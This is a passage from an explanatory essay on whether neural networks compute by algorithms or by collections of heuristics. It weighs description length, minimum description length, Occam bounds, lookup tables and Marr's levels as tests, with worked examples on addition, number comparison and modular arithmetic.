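# Description length as a test of whether a neural network runs an algorithm or a collection of heuristics

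## The dispute about heuristics in neural networks and the measures it uses

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on examples. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so working out what they are takes a good deal of effort. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how the numbers inside a trained network produce its answers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, defines the aim as translating those inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. This assumes that there is an algorithm to find, and two studies from 2024 cast doubt on that assumption for the tasks they covered.

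In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that large language models (networks that learn to continue text) do basic arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of simple rules that each cover some of the inputs, rather than by running a robust algorithm or recalling memorised sums. In the other study, researchers examined Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Their best guess was that it works out the position on the board with many independent local rules, which they contrasted with "a crisp algorithm with a short description length". Measuring description length might help settle such disputes, but neither group stated how short a description has to be to count as an algorithm.

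Whether a network runs an algorithm or a collection of heuristics matters most to people who hope to write down everything it does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this programme ambitious interpretability in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Its supporters argue that a partial understanding cannot guarantee safety, because the unexplained part could hide a failure. Fine-grained analysis takes a lot of work, however, and is sometimes infeasible for the largest models. The dispute is therefore partly about how much work a full account would take. If a network solves a task by one compact procedure, the account might fit on a page and need checking only once. If it uses thousands of separate rules, the account may need thousands of entries, each checked separately, and could omit a rule that decides an important case.

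### Networks, circuits and ablation

A network consists of neurons in successive layers. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. One common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, both weights are 1, and the bias is −1. The sum is −1, 0 or 1, so the activation is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. This neuron detects that pattern, and other weights would make it detect something else. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the examples.

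A neural network's architecture and its weights, which number in the billions for a large language model, together completely describe what it does. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, argues that such a description is uninformative as an algorithm, because people expect to be able to understand an algorithm and explain it to each other.

Both studies of 2024 examined transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of text, or moves in a game) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds something to it. The layer's attention heads carry information from one position to another. Its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, is the block that contains the neurons, and it transforms the information at a single position. Leaving aside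 a rescaling step, the stream after two layers is a plain sum,

h₂ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂,

where h₀ is the encoded input and the other terms are what the attention heads and the MLPs have added. At the end the network converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a higher score makes that token more probable. Because the contributions add up, many components can each nudge the score of an answer without any one of them settling it.

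A circuit is the part of a network that does a particular job. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's computation, in which the nodes are components and the edges are the flow of information between them. (The nodes can also be features, patterns of activation that stand for a concept. Researchers often prefer these to single neurons, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.)

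Their standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. After A B C A B, the right continuation is C. An attention head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also stores the fact that B came just before it. At the second B, a head in a later layer attends to that position and raises the score of C as the next token. This description fits in three sentences and applies to any tokens in place of the letters.

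To find out whether a component matters, researchers ablate it: they run the network, overwrite the component's activation with a reference value, and see what happens to the output. The reference value may be zero, or the component's average activation over many inputs; Nikankin and colleagues used both. Ablation supports two different claims about a circuit, and the survey gives each a score:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated ÷ performance of the intact network)

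sufficiency = performance with everything outside the circuit ablated ÷ performance of the intact network

If a network answers 90% of questions correctly, and 30% after researchers ablate the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. If the circuit alone answers 81% correctly, its sufficiency is 81/90, or 0.9. Real circuits seldom reach 1 on both, because networks tend to have redundant pathways and components outside the circuit may handle edge cases. Such scores measure faithfulness, how closely a proposed explanation reproduces the network's behaviour or its internal computation.

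A researcher can learn from two high ablation scores where the computation takes place, but not whether the thousand neurons found there implement a thousand rules or one procedure. Determining that requires some measure of how long a description of the circuit has to be.

### Description length

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it in a stated language. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that any regularity in data makes it possible to describe the data in fewer symbols.

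A string of 1,000 letters that alternates between A and B takes 1,000 bits to write out, at one bit per letter. The instruction "print AB 500 times" specifies the same string in 18 characters, which is 144 bits at 8 bits per character. For a million letters, the instruction grows by three characters, while the written-out version grows by 999,000 bits. If a coin flip determines each letter instead, the string almost certainly has no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so the instruction has to contain the string itself and saves nothing.

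Most strings, like the coin-toss string, cannot be compressed much. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain why in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short descriptions, so in any given language, fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Some strings fall in between. If a biased coin produces A four times as often as B, the string still looks messy, but a good code can use the imbalance to compress 1,000 letters to roughly 720 bits.

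The description "Print AB 500 times" relies on a reader who knows English. Kolmogorov complexity removes this looseness by fixing the language. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the object on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Switching to another universal programming language changes the value by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so in practice people use the length of the shortest description they have found, which is an upper bound because a shorter one may exist.

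Real data rarely follow a rule without fail, and here the minimum description length principle (MDL) comes in, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It tells the investigator to prefer the hypothesis that minimises

L(rule) + L(data given rule).

The first term is the length of the rule, and the second is the length of the data when encoded for a reader who already knows the rule. This is a two-part code, which *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) presents as a message. A sender and a receiver both have a list of inputs, but only the sender has the correct labels. The sender transmits a hypothesis, then the labels encoded using that hypothesis. If the hypothesis predicts the labels well, the second part is short.

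Suppose somebody flips three letters in the alternating string. The rule still costs 144 bits. Each exception needs its position, and 10 bits are enough to pick out one position in 1,000. The total is 174 bits, plus a few more to say how many exceptions there are, which is still far below 1,000. With 86 exceptions the total passes 1,000 bits, and this crude way of listing them has used up the whole saving. (A better code for the exceptions would postpone the point.)

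The opposite mistake is to choose a rule that has no exceptions because it is as long as the data. The lecture note *Minimum Description Length Learning* gives the example of fitting a polynomial with K coefficients to K points. The polynomial can pass through every point exactly, but its coefficients are no more compact than the K values they replace.

Researchers now use the same formula for neural networks. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives it as L(M) + L(D | M), where a model M replaces the rule and D is the data.

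### Stored answers, heuristics and general procedures

When researchers ask how a network solves a task, they have three kinds of answer in mind, two of which are "heuristic" and "algorithm". A small example helps distinguish them. A network receives two different whole numbers between 0 and 999, digit by digit, and has to identify the larger one. It assigns a score to each of the two possible answers, "first" and "second", and the one with the higher score is its output.

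The network could store the answer for each of the 999,000 ordered pairs of different numbers. A complete list of a function's inputs and their outputs is called its input-output table. The extreme case is a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981, which philosophers call Blockhead. It passes for intelligent by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a hierarchy of mechanisms. They put this sort of memorisation near the bottom, along with heuristics that exploit shallow correlations, and at the top they put compact circuits that connect many facts under one principle.

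The network could add up heuristics. A heuristic is a simple rule that applies only to some inputs and makes certain answers more likely but doesn't determine the output by itself. Two examples are "If the first number begins with 9, raise the score of 'first'" and "If the second number is below 200, raise the score of 'first'". Each rule is sometimes wrong, and the network's answer depends on the total.

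Or it could compare the hundreds digits, then the tens if the hundreds are equal, then the units if the tens are equal too. This general procedure treats every input the same way and extends to longer numbers without new rules.

Beckmann and Queloz stress that these mechanisms coexist within a single model, so it makes sense to ask which of them handles a given task.

Pure storage is the easiest to recognise. Researchers can keep some of the pairs out of the training data and test the network on them. A network that has only stored answers will do no better than guessing.

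Heuristics are hard to distinguish from general procedures. Both can handle inputs that never occurred in training, and in both cases ablating a particular group of neurons will damage performance. Accuracy doesn't reliably separate them either, although Nikankin and colleagues contrast the imperfect accuracy of the model they studied with the robustness expected of a genuine algorithm. A network that implements a procedure with slightly inaccurate weights will also make mistakes, and a set of heuristics can be right every time.

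A network could do the comparison task with 54 rules, such as "if the hundreds digit of the first number is 7, add 700 to the score of 'first'". There is one rule for each digit from 1 to 9, in each of the three places, for each of the two numbers. Each rule applies to a tenth of the inputs, and none settles the answer alone. Together, they make each score equal to its number, so the larger number always gets the higher score. A researcher who ablates the rules one at a time will find 54 separate heuristics, each of which matters only for its own share of the inputs, while one who looks at the total scores will find a network that works out the value of each number and picks the larger.

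## The proposal: an algorithm is a description much shorter than the input-output table

One proposal for settling cases like the comparison network is that a system computes by an algorithm if what it does has a description much shorter than its complete input-output table. This test compares the two lengths without examining the network's parts.

### The criterion and its two scores

Take a function that turns n input bits into m output bits. It has 2ⁿ possible inputs. If the writer and the reader of the table agree to go through the inputs in numerical order, the table can leave them out and list only the outputs, so its length is

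T = m · 2ⁿ bits.

Let L be the length in bits of a description, written in a fixed language, from which a reader can work out the output for every input. The function counts as algorithmic if L is far below T for at least one such description.

Very small tasks cannot pass because their tables are too short for a program to be much shorter. With three input bits and one output bit, the table has 8 bits, which is one character of program text. With 20 input bits, it has 1,048,576 bits, so a program can be much shorter. L never needs to exceed T by much, because a program can contain the whole table and print it. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the extra length beyond the table grows only with the logarithm of the table's length.

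It is easier to prove that a function passes this test than that it fails. One short description is enough to prove that it passes, but a short description may exist even if nobody has found one.

The two obvious scores are the difference T − L, which is the number of bits the description saves, and the ratio L/T, which is the fraction of the table's length that remains. They can give opposite impressions. For a function with 20 input bits and one output bit, a description of 524,288 bits has a ratio of 0.5. Few people would call that an algorithm, yet it saves more than half a million bits. A description only 100 bits shorter than the table has a ratio of 0.9999, which looks like no compression, yet hardly any functions have a description even that much shorter than their table.

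So "much shorter" needs a purpose before it can have a threshold. The difference is the better score for someone who wants to know whether the function has any pattern. The ratio is better for someone who has to write the description down and check it, and who wants to know how much of that work the pattern saves. A cut-off at one hundredth of the table would be a convention, since nothing special happens between 0.011 and 0.009. (One could also require L to grow slowly as inputs get longer, but that applies to a family of tasks and not to a single table.)

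Neither score alone separates heuristics from procedures. The input-output table for the comparison task takes 999,000 bits, while the network's 54 rules take about 1,000 bits.

### How rare a short description is

Most tables, like most strings, cannot be compressed much, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables. There are 2^T different tables of T bits, each defining a different function, but only 2^(T−c) − 1 bit strings are more than c bits shorter than that, and each string describes at most one function. Fewer than one function in 2^c therefore has a description more than c bits shorter than its table. With 10 input bits and one output bit, T is 1,024, and the chance that a table filled in at random has a description below 924 bits is less than one in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰).

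This makes passing the test informative, provided the description language was fixed before anyone looked at the function. Otherwise a researcher could add a one-letter command for that function and declare it simple.

People don't choose tasks at random. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, observe that many practical learning problems involve highly structured data, and they regard it as an open question why the data people care about are so simple. If most tasks people give networks have short descriptions, a pass is much less surprising than a one-in-2¹⁰⁰ event. It shows that the function isn't an arbitrary table, but hardly anyone thought addition was one.

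### The table for addition up to 1,000

Addition is a convenient test case because everybody knows an algorithm for it. Let the inputs be two non-negative integers whose sum is at most 1,000. The sum 0 comes from one pair, the sum 1 from two pairs, and in general the sum s from s + 1 pairs, so the number of pairs is

1 + 2 + … + 1,001 = 1,001 × 1,002 / 2 = 501,501.

There are 1,001 possible answers, and picking out one of them takes log₂ 1,001 ≈ 9.97 bits. The table therefore has 501,501 × 9.97, or about 5.0 million bits. (Two ten-bit numbers and a ten-bit answer would give m · 2ⁿ = 10 · 2²⁰, about 10.5 million bits, but more than half of those inputs are pairs that the task excludes.)

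A better code brings the figure down a little by giving shorter code words to larger sums, which are more common. The ideal length is about 9 bits for the sum 1,000, which occurs 1,001 times, and about 19 bits for the sum 0, which occurs once. With these code words, the table takes about 4.9 million bits. A code that uses only how often each answer occurs cannot make the table much shorter.

A program can be much shorter than the table because it uses the relation between the inputs and the answer. In Python, one line of 32 characters reads two numbers and prints their sum. At 8 bits per character that is 256 bits, roughly one twenty-thousandth of the table. The line is this short partly because Python has addition built in. In a language without it, the program would have to add digit by digit and carry, as taught in school, which would make it several times as long but still tiny compared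 with the table's 5 million bits.

### When a table is too big to be there

A fair comparison between a program and a lookup table lets the table be shortened in every reasonable way. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood worked out how small a table can get while remaining a table. He considers a black box that gives the right answers and whose program has a known length. The program either calculates the function or searches a stored list of inputs and outputs. Harwood lets the list use any code words and adds a small program to encode and decode them, but requires every input and every output to keep its own entry.

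Suppose the list has M entries, inputs and outputs together, and that the i-th distinct entry occurs rᵢ times and has a code word of ℓᵢ bits. The reader has to be able to tell where one code word ends and the next begins. This is possible only if

2^(−ℓ₁) + 2^(−ℓ₂) + … ≤ 1,

a condition known as the Kraft–McMillan inequality. It works like a budget, in which short code words are expensive. The cheapest way to spend the budget is to set ℓᵢ = log₂(M/rᵢ), which gives frequent entries the short words. The smallest possible list then has

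r₁ log₂(M/r₁) + r₂ log₂(M/r₂) + … bits.

If all the entries are different, this is M log₂ M. The table grows as the box handles more inputs, while a program that calculates the function can stay the same. In the addition example, raising the largest sum from 1,000 to 2,000 increases the table from 5 million bits to about 22 million, but the line of Python doesn't change.

Harwood's example uses a function that appends a thousand zeros to its input, and a black box whose program is a million bits long. A list of different entries reaches a million bits at about 63,000 entries, or 31,500 inputs with their outputs. If the box gives the correct output for more inputs than that, it cannot be using a lookup table, though it may still be calculating another function that matches on the inputs tried so far. The quickest way to rule out a table is to choose inputs with many different outputs, because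 repeated outputs compress well. With only a handful of inputs, the table may be shorter than the program.

His formula counts the bits needed to store the inputs as well as the outputs, which gives roughly 15 million bits for the addition task. A complete table in a fixed order doesn't need to store its inputs, so the criterion's threshold of 5 million bits is harder to beat.

Readers of the post objected that tables and calculations lie on a spectrum, since a program can simplify its input first and look up the rest. Harwood accepted that hybrids exist and discussed a program that squares the remainder of x after division by 10. The program can work out the remainder and then look up its square in a ten-row table. He counts this as calculating the function, because the first step captures something true of every input. He also conceded that when a table can hold every possible input, it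 does not differ from the program in any way that interests him. He has in mind systems such as language models, which can receive more different sentences than they could ever store.

A language model with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion bits, enough to hold the 5-million-bit table for addition up to 1,000 about 3,200 times over, so its size doesn't rule out a table for this task. To show that the model runs an algorithm, a researcher would have to look inside it and produce a short description of how it adds.

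### Why short rules were expected to generalise

The interest in short rules predates interpretability and comes from learning theory, the mathematics of when a rule that fits past data will also fit new data. Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* traces the central result to a 1987 paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. Many people read this result as a proof of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, but Herrmann rejects that reading.

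The argument takes three steps. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer on a share ε of inputs. The chance that it nevertheless gets k independent random samples right is (1 − ε)^k, which is at most e^(−εk). There are at most 2^L rules with descriptions of L bits, so the chance that any rule this bad survives all k samples is at most 2^L · e^(−εk). Set this equal to a small number δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every L-bit rule that fits all k samples has an error of at most

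ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / k.

The error here is the probability of a wrong answer on a new input from the same source as the samples.

For the 256-bit addition program, 10,000 samples and δ = 0.01, the bound is (177.4 + 4.6)/10,000, or 1.8%. Lowering it to 1% takes 18,205 samples. A rule as long as the whole table would need about 346 million samples for the same guarantee, but there are only 501,501 different pairs to sample, so the bound is useless for the table.

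The rule doesn't have to be the shortest one that fits the data. Finding the shortest is computationally intractable for some kinds of rule, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis explain that Blumer and colleagues designed their "Occam algorithms" to avoid this problem. An Occam algorithm may return a longer rule, as long as the rule's length grows more slowly than the number of samples. L/k then still shrinks towards zero as samples accumulate, and so does the error bound.

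Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, applied the argument to neural networks. They defined a small programming language with loops, conditions and basic arithmetic, and showed how to turn any program in it into a network. Each statement becomes a few layers. A loop becomes many copies of the same layers, which their description language can represent as one block and the number of times it repeats. A network built from a short program can therefore be very large and still have a short description.

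Their theorem concerns the shortest network that fits k random examples of what some program does. Because the network built from the program also fits the examples, the shortest one is no longer than that. Both belong to the set of networks up to a certain description length, and there are only so many of those. Two networks in the set that disagree on more than a share ε of inputs are unlikely to agree on all k examples, and adding up this small chance over all pairs keeps it small. For a program with S statements and V variables whose values never exceed B, the average error is at most

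C · S³V² ln B / k,

where C is a constant that they leave unspecified.

One application is to prime numbers. A program can test whether a number is prime by trying all products of two smaller numbers, which takes 11 statements and 9 variables. Suppose a network is trained on k random whole numbers up to N, each labeled prime or not prime, without being given a definition of a prime. The network with the shortest description that fits these examples errs on new numbers with a probability of order (ln N)/k. Because only about one number in ln N is prime, a rule that always answers "not prime" is also right most of the time. The network's error rate is well below that rule's when k is much larger than (ln N)².

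For N = 1,000,000, (ln N)² is only 191, but the factor S³V² is 107,811 for this program, and B is N². If C were 1, the guarantee would improve on the lazy rule only after about 41 million examples, far more than there are numbers to test. The theorem is informative for very large N but gives no useful figure for a task of everyday size.

Its relevance to trained networks is limited too. Chatterjee and Sudijono say that it gives no practical way to find the shortest network apart from brute-force search, and that it doesn't cover networks trained by gradient methods, which include nearly all networks in use. It also doesn't show that the shortest network works like the program. If all the sampled numbers were composite, for example, the shortest network would answer "not prime" every time.

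### Shalizi's objection

The statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts the theorem but not the lesson drawn from it. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), Shalizi argues that the proof works because there are few short bit strings. Someone who finds a short rule has searched a small space, and the proof would work equally well for any other small space.

His counterexample uses extremely long rules. He numbers all possible rules and considers only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m up to the number of samples. With 1,000 samples there are 168 such primes, so there are 168 rules. The chance that a given rule with an error of 1% or more fits all 1,000 samples is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so the chance that any such rule among the 168 does is at most about 0.7%. If one of the 168 fits, its user can be as confident in it as in a short rule, even though most of these rules have numbers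 with too many digits to write down.

He is right about the proof, because length enters it only through the count 2^L. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, reaches a similar view from a more general theory. In that theory, the guarantees apply to classes of rules and depend on how many different patterns a class can fit, so a class with a few very complicated rules counts as simple. In the version that covers many classes at once, the user gives each class a weight in advance, with a total of at most 1, and a class with a lower weight gets a larger penalty. If every rule is its own class and an L-bit rule gets the weight 2^(−L), the penalty depends on L. But the mathematics doesn't require those weights, and a long rule could have a high one.

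The counterexample is weaker than it looks because its rules have short descriptions. For example, "the rule whose number is m^(m^m), with m = 997" fits on one line. Similarly, a member of any small set that can be specified briefly can be described using the set's description plus log₂ of the set's size in bits. Shalizi notes, however, that an equally sparse random set of numbers would serve just as well as the primes. The members of a random set have no short description in an ordinary language. Their descriptions are short only for a reader who already has the list, and that version of the objection succeeds. The bound requires a short description in terms of something agreed before the data came in.

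Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree that the proof depends on the size of the set, but they point out that the set must also contain the right rule, or one close to it. Shalizi's guarantee applies if one of his 168 rules fits the data, and for almost any real task none of them will. Choosing a small set that contains the right rule normally requires knowing something about that rule. Ordering rules by length requires very little such knowledge, because a search that starts with the shortest rules and gradually allows longer ones will eventually include the right one. The number of rules considered stays fairly small if the right rule is short, but the method has no advantage if it is long. Averaged over all possible functions, no method of learning beats guessing, so a preference for short rules relies on the assumption that the tasks people meet tend to have short rules.

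Sterkenburg adds a reason why the bet and the bound so often go together. On any reasonable measure of length there are more long rules than short ones, so a limit on length usually produces a small class, but a limit on the number of parameters does not. For example, the curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but a suitable α can separate any finite set of points, however they are labelled. Counting bits captures this flexibility where counting parameters misses it, because fitting more points requires writing α to more digits.

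Shalizi's point implies that a short description of a trained network is easier to check than a long one. Its brevity doesn't show that the network is likely to be right, or that nature prefers short descriptions. Suppose a researcher claims that a network adds correctly, states the claim in 256 bits of a language chosen beforehand, and finds that it correctly predicts the network's output on all of 18,205 random pairs. By the Occam bound, the researcher can be 99% confident that the claim fails on at most 1% of pairs. For sums up to 1,000, the network could still do something else on as many as 5,015 pairs.

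## What is being described: the function, the weights or the computation

Even if such a claim held for all 501,501 pairs, it would not establish how the network adds. A device that stores every sum gives the same answers as one that carries digits, so a description of the answers fits both.

### The same-function objection

This objection came up in a discussion of a small network that learned to add. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, proposes that training amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data. One of its examples is a transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are 113², or 12,769, possible pairs, and the network was trained on only a fraction of them, say 30%. It soon got these right but did no better than chance on the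 others. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps.

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. It combines the sines and cosines of the inputs a and b using trigonometric identities, and scores every possible answer c with a sum of terms that depend on

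cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

one for each of a few frequencies k. All these cosines equal 1 when c is the right answer, and for wrong answers they tend to cancel. The essay concludes that the network first stored associations and later found a method.

A reader objected in a comment that generalisation is a property of the function and not of the implementation. A lookup table and a trigonometric network generalise in the same way if they compute the same function, so talk of "short programs" is probably talk of simple functions. Applied to the criterion, the argument goes like this:

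1. Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the object, and not on which program actually produced it.
2. The criterion applies to a function, which is fully specified by its input-output table.
3. A device that stores the right answer for all 12,769 pairs has the same input-output table as the trigonometric network.
4. The two therefore have the same Kolmogorov complexity, and they pass or fail together.
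5. Yet one of them looks up its answers and the other works them out.

If all five are true, the criterion cannot distinguish a lookup table from an algorithm. Both devices pass here because one line of Python does the same job as the table, which takes about 87,000 bits.

The third premise requires a complete table. The half-trained network doesn't have one, since it gets most of the unseen pairs wrong and so computes a different function. A system that accepts too many inputs to store can't have one either. But a large language model has ample room to store every sum up to 1,000, so the objection applies to the kind of task that the studies of heuristics examine.

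Someone could reject the fifth premise and hold that what a system computes depends only on its inputs and outputs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) notes that an exhaustive lookup table would then be computationally identical to any system with the same input-output behaviour, and that most theorists consider the two distinct.

The essay's author replied to the comment by placing an "effective program" between the weights and the function. Two networks can compute the same function with different effective programs, so further training may change them differently. This is a good reason to care about the difference between effective programs, but by giving it, the author concedes that the function's complexity doesn't capture that difference. The author also admitted that it is not at all obvious how to define an effective program precisely.

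The essay's working definition of a program is a solution made of simple pieces that each operate on few inputs. A piece that took every input would be a lookup table. By this definition, the 54 rules for comparing numbers form a program, because each rule reads a single digit. But enough two-input logic gates can implement any lookup table, so the definition must also limit the number of pieces, which brings back the question of length.

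### Networks that differ only on the inside

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed an exact example of the problem in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, comparing a network of four noisy units connected in loops with a chain in which signals only move forward. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, both have the same probability of producing any given result. But their integrated information, a measure used in one theory of consciousness, is 0.28 bits for the looped network and zero for the chain. He and colleagues proved that no number of these input-output trials can certify the difference. Recording one unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

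Trained networks showed similar differences. Thirty small networks learned to report, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence of bits had so far contained an odd number of 1s. To find the units that carried the answer, He and colleagues replaced the activations of a set of units with those from another input and checked whether the network then gave that input's answer. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

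These experiments compare computations without measuring the description length of either. Similarly, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm for detecting whether two models share a mechanistic interpretation, without first interpreting them. To apply the description-length criterion, a researcher still has to decide whether to describe the function, the weights or the computation.

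### Three objects with three lengths

One option is to describe the function the network computes. A short description of the function shows that the outputs follow a pattern and lets a reader predict them. It is misleading as evidence that the network runs an algorithm if the network has stored the pattern's results, as a complete lookup table for modular addition does.

Another candidate is the weight file. Its raw length is useless because every network with the same architecture has the same number of weights at the same precision. Its compressed length is more informative. The weights and a program that runs the architecture are enough to compute every output, so the function's shortest description is longer than that of the weights by at most the length of that program.

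A network's weights can have a short description even when the network is a pure lookup table. For example, a network that adds two whole numbers with a sum of at most 1,000 can have 1,001 input lines for each number, with a 1 on the line for that number and 0 on the rest. It has one hidden neuron for each of the 501,501 possible pairs. The neuron for (3, 4) has weight 1 from "first number is 3", weight 1 from "second number is 4", and a bias of −1, so it is active only for that pair. Its one non-zero output weight raises the score of 7.

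Each neuron has 2,002 input weights, a bias and 1,001 output weights, which makes about 1.5 billion numbers for the whole network, or 24 billion bits at 16 bits each. Three lines of Python with 109 characters print them all:

```
for a in range(1001):
 for b in range(1001-a):
  w=[0]*3004;w[a]=w[1001+b]=w[2003+a+b]=1;w[2002]=-1;print(*w)
```

The file compresses to 872 bits because addition is simple and the table is in order. But the network has a separate neuron for every sum and does no adding, so ablating one neuron removes the answer to only one sum.

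The compressed length can also be misleadingly high. Shuffling the neurons at random changes neither the function nor the way the network computes it, but recording the new order takes about 8.8 million bits, more than the input-output table itself. A compressor that may reorder neurons avoids this cost. (Attempts to estimate the complexity of trained networks from their weights have to deal with such irrelevant detail.)

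The remaining candidate is the computation, the sequence of operations that the network carries out on an input. A short sequence shows that the network reaches that one answer with little work. The lookup table has the shortest sequence of the three methods. If we ignore the neurons that stay at zero, it computes 3 + 4 in one step, in which the neuron for (3, 4) becomes active and raises the score of 7. The school method has to add digits and carry, and the trigonometric method has to combine several sines and cosines. The whole table is long because each of its 501,501 computations uses a different neuron, and we can't see that from a single input.

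### Marr's levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr separated such questions into three levels, using a cash register as his example. The top level concerns what the machine computes and why. It computes addition, a mapping from pairs of numbers to single numbers, which is the right mapping because shoppers expect, for instance, that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods doesn't affect the bill. The middle level concerns how the machine represents numbers and which algorithm it uses, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level concerns which physical parts carry out the algorithm. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the cash register, with very different hardware.

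The complexity of the function belongs to the top level of Marr's scheme. Addition is the same mapping however a machine carries it out, and Marr notes that there are often several algorithms for the same process even when the representation is fixed. The weights belong near the bottom. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* describes an earlier version of the scheme with four levels, including one above the hardware where an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms. A neural network's weights fit that extra level because they stay the same when the network moves to a different chip.

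Whether a network uses heuristics is a question about the middle level. Suppose one network compares numbers with the 54 rules and another compares them digit by digit, starting with the hundreds, and they agree on all 999,000 pairs. Removing the first network's rule for a first number with hundreds digit 7 causes mistakes only when the first number has that digit. Removing the hundreds comparison from the second network causes mistakes whatever the first number's hundreds digit is. Anyone who calls the first network a set of heuristics is predicting the results of such interventions, which the function alone doesn't determine.

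A description of a network's function also omits duplicated mechanisms. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that networks can model one concept with several separate mechanisms, each for different contexts, where a single reused one would have sufficed. For example, a network that uses one adder when the first number is even and another when it is odd computes the same function as a network with a single adder.

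Behaviour can still provide evidence about the middle level. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they reach the limits of their performance or lack critical information. He and Tomaso Poggio concluded, mainly from evidence about human perception, that the brain does not use their first algorithm for depth vision. To find out whether a network calculates sums or looks them up in a stored table, a researcher could test it on numbers above 1,000, where the table has no entries. This test can distinguish the two only by going beyond the inputs on which the two functions agree.

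### Matching the steps

A description of the computation has to get the intermediate steps right as well as the answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the model's activations. A line of Python that adds two numbers is behaviourally faithful to every model that adds correctly, but it gives no intermediate values to compare with the model's activations.

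Matching the steps is not enough either, because a trace, which records every operation a network performs on an input, always matches them perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the trace the straightforward explanation and point out that it is a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for a given input. However, it is rarely illuminating. A model with a billion weights performs about a billion multiplications per token, so at 16 bits per result, the trace of one token takes about 16 billion bits, compared with 5 million for the table of all the sums up to 1,000.

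To pass the test, a network must have a description that matches the steps it computes and is much shorter than a lookup table. Without the first requirement, every network that adds correctly would pass, and without the second, every network would.

The lookup network with 501,501 neurons is still a problem, because the description "For every pair there is a neuron that is active only for that pair and raises the score of its sum" is short and matches every step. A person who reads it will recognise a table, but its length doesn't reveal one. In a second paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish the conciseness of an explanation, which is its description length given the background theory, from its complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Listing the lookup network's neurons one by one takes 501,501 entries, while a program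 that generates the list takes 872 bits. Length therefore reveals the table only if the criterion measures the written-out list, and the same choice arises for the many local rules in Othello-GPT.

More than one description may also match the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate. They tested two algorithms by changing an intermediate value in each, making the corresponding change in the network, and comparing the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. Many different circuits within the network also computed XOR perfectly on their own.

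Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation. They may be right, but the tests that Méloux and colleagues used could not single it out, even in a network with six hidden neurons. One could choose the shortest description that passes the tests. This gives a definite length, but no evidence that the network uses that description. A test that required descriptions to match more intermediate values would leave fewer candidates.

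### Correct answers and actual answers

A description can also have the wrong target if the network makes mistakes. It may describe the task function, which gives the correct answers, instead of the network's function, which includes the mistakes.

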